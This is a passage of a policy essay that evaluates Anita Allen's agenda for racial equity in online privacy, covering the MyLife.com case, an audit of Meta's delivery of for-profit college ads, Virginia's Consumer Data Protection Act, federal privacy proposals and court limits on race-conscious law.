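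In her Penn Program on Regulation lecture, Allen explained that MyLife.com's tactic worked by giving people the impression that others could see criminal information about them, and that they should subscribe to keep track of it. Some of them had no criminal history, or only something like a parking ticket. Someone about to apply for an apartment could not easily ignore such a warning.

The government also brought claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates background reports. It alleged that MyLife had no reasonable procedures to ensure the accuracy of its information or to limit buyers to lawful uses. These claims matter most to Allen's argument because they treat misuse of personal data as a wrong in itself, separate from the misleading sales pitch.

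The court refused to dismiss the suit and granted the government partial summary judgment, deciding some of the claims without a trial. Allen notes in her essay that the credit-reporting claims were not among them. In the lecture, she said that the company "was, in fact, found responsible" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which goes further than the rulings she describes in the essay. The case ended with an injunction and, by her account, $21 million in civil penalties.

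She also said in the lecture that MyLife targeted Black people, but she gave no evidence, and her essay does not mention any allegation of racial targeting. Without evidence of such targeting, the case shows only how a company can use alarming personal data to sell subscriptions.

The essay makes the more modest point that background reports matter especially to people of color, because low income, weak credit and criminal records can combine to keep them from getting necessities. If so, MyLife might have harmed Black people disproportionately while treating everyone the same. Allen does not say how many of its subscribers were Black, which would help to test this. Sweeney's study is better evidence of a racial pattern, because she measured how often ads for Instant Checkmate, which used a similar pitch, appeared beside Black-identifying names. But whoever ran the search saw the ad, and that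 might be an employer or a neighbor.

### For-profit colleges

Allen also counts overpriced for-profit education as predation. Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25 percent of enrollment at these colleges, compared with 14 percent at public ones.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, tested whether Meta's delivery software adds to this difference. They paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities that also offered online degrees and admitted a large share of applicants. For each pair, they ran both ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same target audience, which was half Black and half white. If more white users were online that day, or other advertisers were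 bidding more for them, both ads would be affected equally, so a difference in the racial mix of people shown each ad would come from Meta's software.

Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports where those people are. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences of Black voters from one set of areas and white voters from another. If Meta reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could tell that person's race from the location. They then swapped the areas and repeated the test, in case location itself affected the results.

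The first ads were neutral, with similar wording and no faces. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the public university's ad did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gaps grew when the researchers used the colleges' own ads, in which the for-profit colleges more often showed Black faces and the public ones more often showed white faces. Between Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, the gap was 7 percentage points with neutral ads and 11 with real ones.

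They also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's ad. The difference was significant for two of the three universities.

This study is better evidence for Allen's argument than the MyLife case, because the researchers measured race and ruled out the most obvious other explanations. It also shows exclusion and predation in the same data, since Black users made up a larger share of the people shown ads for the for-profit colleges than of those shown ads for the public universities. The gaps are moderate, though, and many Black users still saw the public universities' ads. The researchers also did not track where users enrolled.

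For-profit colleges have long aimed their recruiting at minorities, so the record of who clicked on their ads partly reflects whom they targeted. Meta's software may then show such an ad to a Black user because other Black people responded to similar ones. This weakens an objection Meta could make, that its software simply shows people what interests them. Imana and colleagues also point out that the disparate-impact doctrine requires a platform to justify an unequal outcome. Meta had applied its Variance Reduction System to housing, job and credit ads but not to education ads.

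In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group in Washington, sued Meta over the same practice. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black people and public college ads to white people. The suit relies on the District of Columbia's human-rights and consumer-protection laws, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the center.

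In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams refused to throw out the case against Meta. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, written by a former employee of the group leading the suit, calls the decision a model for using state laws to protect civil rights against AI systems. At that stage a judge asks only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so the center still had to prove that it did.

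## Legal remedies: Virginia's privacy law, the FTC and a federal data agency

In her African American Online Equity Agenda, Allen asks five questions about any law or institution that governs personal data. The first two are whether it would make racial inequality worse and whether its neutrally worded rules would affect racial groups unequally. The other three are whether it would reduce discriminatory surveillance, discriminatory exclusion, and fraud or exploitation aimed at Black people.

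Accounts of the surveillance test differ. *Online Privacy Anti-Racism*, a summary of the essay from Allen's law school, lists the “elimination” of discriminatory oversurveillance but only the “reduction” of exclusion and fraud. In her University of Virginia School of Law interview, Allen spoke of reducing all three. A law that halved discriminatory oversurveillance would therefore pass the test as described in the interview but fail the summary's version. Even the stricter version would allow some cameras in public housing, which Allen accepts, because it covers only surveillance that discriminates.

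Allen applied the agenda to one state law and two federal proposals. It works better as a list of harms for lawmakers to look for than as a way to rank laws, because it has no scoring system for comparing two laws that do well on different questions.

### Virginia's law on paper

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act passed in 2021 and took effect in January 2023. Allen chose to examine it over the California and Colorado laws because about a fifth of Virginians are Black and the state has a history of Jim Crow laws. The chief sponsor in the House of Delegates, Cliff Hayes, is African American, and several co-sponsors were people of color. But Microsoft and Amazon also endorsed the bill, and Allen said in her Penn Program on Regulation lecture that their support “ought to give us pause.”

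The Act has two anti-discrimination clauses, both in the section of the Code of Virginia titled *Data controller responsibilities; transparency*. One forbids companies to process personal data in ways that violate existing state and federal discrimination laws. Such processing was already illegal, but the clause gives the state a second way to pursue a company that, for example, uses data to break fair-housing law.

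The other clause forbids companies to penalize customers for using their rights under the Act. It is narrower than the ban on discriminatory prices and services that Allen described in the lecture, and it has nothing to do with race. Under a large exception, a company may charge customers more or give them worse service if they opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data or some profiling, which gives people with little money the most reason not to opt out.

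Another provision addresses Allen's second test more directly. Under the Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments*, a company must assess any profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of “unlawful disparate impact” on consumers. But the company does the assessment itself, so the protection depends heavily on whether anyone checks it.

The Act does least about surveillance. According to FindLaw, it exempts all state and local government bodies, including the police, as well as nonprofits and universities. Allen found it unclear why all nonprofits and the police were exempt, though the exemptions probably helped the bill pass unanimously. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations*, companies can still answer subpoenas and cooperate with law enforcement. Under the Code's *Definitions*, photographs and data generated from them do not count as “biometric data”, so much of the raw material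 of facial recognition does not get the extra protection given to such data.

The Act's definitions matter in all three cases in Allen's essay. Geofeedia, for example, searched public posts, and the Act does not count information as personal data if a consumer has made it available to the general public, so the company could probably have run the same service in Virginia.

Facebook inferred users' racial categories largely from their activity on the site. The Act's definition of targeted advertising excludes ads based on activity within a company's own sites, so opting out would not have stopped Facebook from using that activity to choose ads. Users would have had a better argument under the rule requiring companies to get consent before processing data revealing race. Facebook could have replied that an “ethnic affinity” reveals people's interests rather than their race.

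MyLife.com used background information, including criminal histories. Virginia's privacy law does not count information from government records as personal data, and it exempts credit-report data that federal law already regulates. Many fraudsters would also be too small for the law to cover, because it applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Virginians a year, or of at least 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data.

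### Who enforces it

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. *The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* (Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2026) explains that a company gets 30 days to correct a violation before the state can sue for up to $7,500 per violation. Correction makes sense for a missing privacy notice but does little for a renter who never saw an ad for an apartment, because someone else has moved in by the time the company fixes its system.

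The Act gives individuals no private right of action. Virginia's trial lawyers objected that this made consumers' protection depend on the attorney general's politics. Allen noted that the lawyers wanted the fees from such suits, but she thought their objection had merit, especially in a former Confederate state. An attorney general with no interest in racial discrimination could leave the anti-discrimination clause unenforced, and a Black Virginian could not sue under it herself.

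The state has since used the Act mainly to protect children. Amendments in 2024 restricted the use of data about children under 13. A 2025 amendment limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changes the limit. The legislature passed it unanimously, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *AG Continues to Defend New Social Media Restrictions*. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued to block the amendment, and the suit held up enforcement, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia attorney general to enforce social media limits for minors* (2026). Attorney General Jay Jones then announced, in his office's *Attorney General Jay Jones Takes Steps to Keep Virginia’s Children Safe*, that he intended to enforce the limit fully.

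Jones has also acted against technology companies in other ways. In July 2026, the Virginia Attorney General's Office reported in *What Virginians Are Seeing* (2026) more than $650,000 for Virginia from a multistate suit against the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Another of the office's roundups mentions a $353 million settlement with Meta. The 23andMe suit was about a data breach, not discrimination, and it is unclear whether either case relied on the Consumer Data Protection Act.

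The amendment to Virginia's privacy law that is most useful for Allen's purposes bans companies from selling precise geolocation data, meaning data that places someone within 1,750 feet. Since it took effect on July 1, 2026, a data broker can no longer legally sell a list of the phones that were at a protest. The amendment does not mention race, but Black protesters may benefit more than most people if police watch their protests more closely. However, the ban covers only sales for money, and the police can still collect location data themselves.

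### The FTC bureau that Congress never funded

In September 2021 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted to give the Federal Trade Commission $1 billion for a new bureau to handle privacy, data security, identity theft and related abuses. Allen thought the money could help with predation in particular. The FTC already had a strategy for fighting fraud in Black and Latino communities, described in reports from 2016 and 2021. President Biden had also chosen Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who had studied the surveillance of minorities, as a commissioner.

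Allen cautioned that the FTC's main power, over unfair or deceptive business practices, may not cover every civil-rights problem. It could act against a company like Geofeedia, for instance, but not against the police who bought its software. She also warned that a later commission might have different priorities.

The money was part of Biden's Build Back Better bill, which passed the House in November 2021 but not the Senate. Congress left the bureau out of the Inflation Reduction Act, the smaller law it passed in 2022.

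Even without the bureau, the FTC was able to act against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid under its existing powers. In December 2023 it accused the company of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It alleged that false alerts were more likely at stores in neighborhoods where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The case involved both surveillance and exclusion, since employees followed some customers around and told others to leave. It also counts somewhat against Allen's view of race-neutral law, because the FTC brought it under a general ban on unfair practices.

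That approach depends on who runs the FTC. President Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, its chair in January 2025, and in March he dismissed Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the only Democratic commissioners. Allen's hopes for the agency had depended on diverse leadership, new funding and a commitment to communities of color. The funding never came, and the leadership and its commitments could change with an election.

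### The Data Protection Act and the bill that followed

Allen liked the Data Protection Act of 2021 best. This bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have created a federal data protection agency with its own civil-rights office. The office would have had to ensure that companies' handling of personal data was fair and non-discriminatory "in treatment and effect", a phrase that covers unintended harm as well as deliberate discrimination. It would also have promoted data practices that widened access to housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education and health care.

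A research unit would have measured disparate impacts, and another unit would have taken complaints from the public. This design does well on Allen's second test, because officials would have looked for unequal effects continually instead of guessing at them while drafting a law. But she doubted that the agency would have the necessary expertise and political will. She also thought the bill was very unlikely to pass, and it expired in January 2023 without a vote.

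In the lecture, Allen asked whether the bill mentioned Black people and answered only that it could help them. She hoped the civil-rights office would later name the problems of particular groups. The proposal she praised most therefore relied on a general ban on discrimination and on officials required to look for it. This approach is weaker than the race-conscious law she calls for elsewhere, but probably easier to defend in court.

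Congress came closer to a privacy law in 2024. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan proposal, at first included a section forbidding companies to use personal data in ways that discriminate. David Brody (2024), of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told a House committee that his group was “encouraged” by it. In June, House members removed the section from a revised draft. Civil-rights groups objected, and the committee canceled its vote on the bill.

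Allen had warned about this kind of bargain two years earlier. On the podcast Tech Refactored, she said that lawmakers might tell African Americans to wait until a general privacy law had passed, and called this “a bad move.” In 2024 lawmakers dropped the civil-rights section, and the general law still did not pass.

Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could undo some state privacy protections. Virginia joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies in opposing it because it would override state privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Jay Jones Opposes Federal Legislation*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office.

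### Should the law treat race as sensitive?

Virginia's privacy law classes data “revealing racial or ethnic origin” as sensitive and requires companies to get a customer's consent before processing it. Allen told the University of Virginia School of Law that she was “very worried” about this protection, which she fears could obstruct affirmative action in education, employment and health services. She also finds it odd that people can waive the protection if it is so important.

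The Act's exemptions make Allen's fear less pressing. They cover universities, health providers under federal medical-privacy law, and data that employers collect about job applicants for hiring. An employer can therefore still record applicants' race to check whether it hires fairly.

The rule is more likely to hinder an ordinary business that wants to know whether its ads or prices disadvantage Black customers. If the business asks for consent, it can study only the people who agree, and they may differ from those who refuse. A company that needs racial data to comply with another law can still use it, but a voluntary check is less clearly protected. On Allen's first test, the rule could make racial inequality worse by making it harder to detect.

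Virginia's requirement that companies get consent before processing sensitive data does little to reduce surveillance, exclusion or predation. The police are exempt, and a business that deceives its customers can deceive them into consenting. The rule should stop a company from openly sorting customers by race without their consent, but it is hard to apply to racial proxies such as names and addresses. If these count as data "revealing" race, companies need consent for almost everything they hold. Otherwise, a company can discriminate by zip code without handling sensitive data.

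A privacy rule can also backfire by hiding facts that would help a Black person. In *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2008), Lior Strahilevitz argues for open criminal records because employers who can't see them may judge applicants by race instead.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested a version of this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and used names to suggest that he was Black or white.

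Before the laws, white applicants to companies that asked about criminal records got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those companies removed the question, the gap grew to 43 percent. Agan and Starr used the many employers that had never asked as a comparison group, which made it less likely that an unrelated change in the job market had caused the increase. They concluded that employers were probably relying on overestimates of how many Black men had convictions.

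This is strong evidence for Strahilevitz's mechanism, at least at the first stage of hiring, since the experiment measured callbacks and not job offers. The experiment doesn't show that records should be open to everyone. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without a record, so the question badly hurts people with convictions, who are disproportionately Black. Removing the question shifts some of that harm to Black men with clean records.

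The experiment also does not directly test Virginia's rule, which restricts data about race itself. The employers could infer race from a name but lacked the criminal record. In both situations, though, a decision-maker who loses one piece of information may guess it from what is left.

Allen did not explain in the interview why she disagreed with Strahilevitz. Her closest reply was a more general one on Tech Refactored, after the host suggested that ending targeted advertising might hurt poor people by forcing free websites to charge. Allen compared this to the claim that enslaved people would suffer if slavery ended, and said “we have to be very careful” about arguments with that structure.

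The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits when someone says that protection harms the protected, but it does not refute Agan and Starr's finding, because they measured the harm. Allen could reply that the state should punish employers who treat race as a sign of criminality instead of publishing everyone's record to satisfy them. That is reasonable in principle, but enforcers would have to catch employers who never explain why they didn't call an applicant back. Her first test fits the evidence better than her disagreement does.

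### Naming race in the law

Allen argues for naming groups in privacy laws partly because of enforcement. She thinks people obey and enforce these laws unequally, so a rule written to protect everyone may protect poor Black women least. If a law names African Americans, an official who helps only white complainants cannot claim to have enforced it. She also doubts that the words "civil rights" in a statute guarantee results. Most of the new privacy bills she had seen contained a clause on discrimination, but a clause that only refers to older laws adds no new measures.

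The main legal obstacle is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government rule treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), decided after Allen's essay appeared, the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test. It found that the programs had goals too vague to measure, overly crude racial categories and no clear end point. The Court still allows race-conscious remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but not for the effects of discrimination in society at large.

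If Allen's suggested rule on Facebook advertising protected Black users but not white users from exclusion, it would classify people by race, and a court would probably strike it down. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by banning the exclusion of any user by race and naming African Americans in the findings that explain why the law is needed. This would keep some of the emphasis Allen wants, though officials who ignore a general rule might ignore its findings too.

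A law that requires platforms to report how often each racial group sees housing ads is legally much safer, because it measures outcomes by race without treating anyone differently. A law can also forbid unequal effects without singling out a race. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), while warning that remedies must not become racial quotas.

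These categories can overlap. Meta's housing settlement covered every racial group but relied on estimates of users' race. Because Meta agreed to this, no court had to decide whether the government could have imposed it without the company's consent.

Laws against unequal effects have also weakened since Allen wrote. In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Tech Policy Press' *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize Race Neutrality* argues that the Court's conservative majority has undermined the practice of looking at outcomes as well as intent in voting-rights cases. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, describes a Supreme Court decision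 that further weakened Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

An executive order cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act, and renters can still sue under it for disparate impact, as the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case did. This private right of action is more important now than it was in 2022, when Allen could hope that federal officials would bring such cases. Virginia's privacy law has no private right of action, so a Black Virginian whose only claim is under that law has to wait for the attorney general to act.
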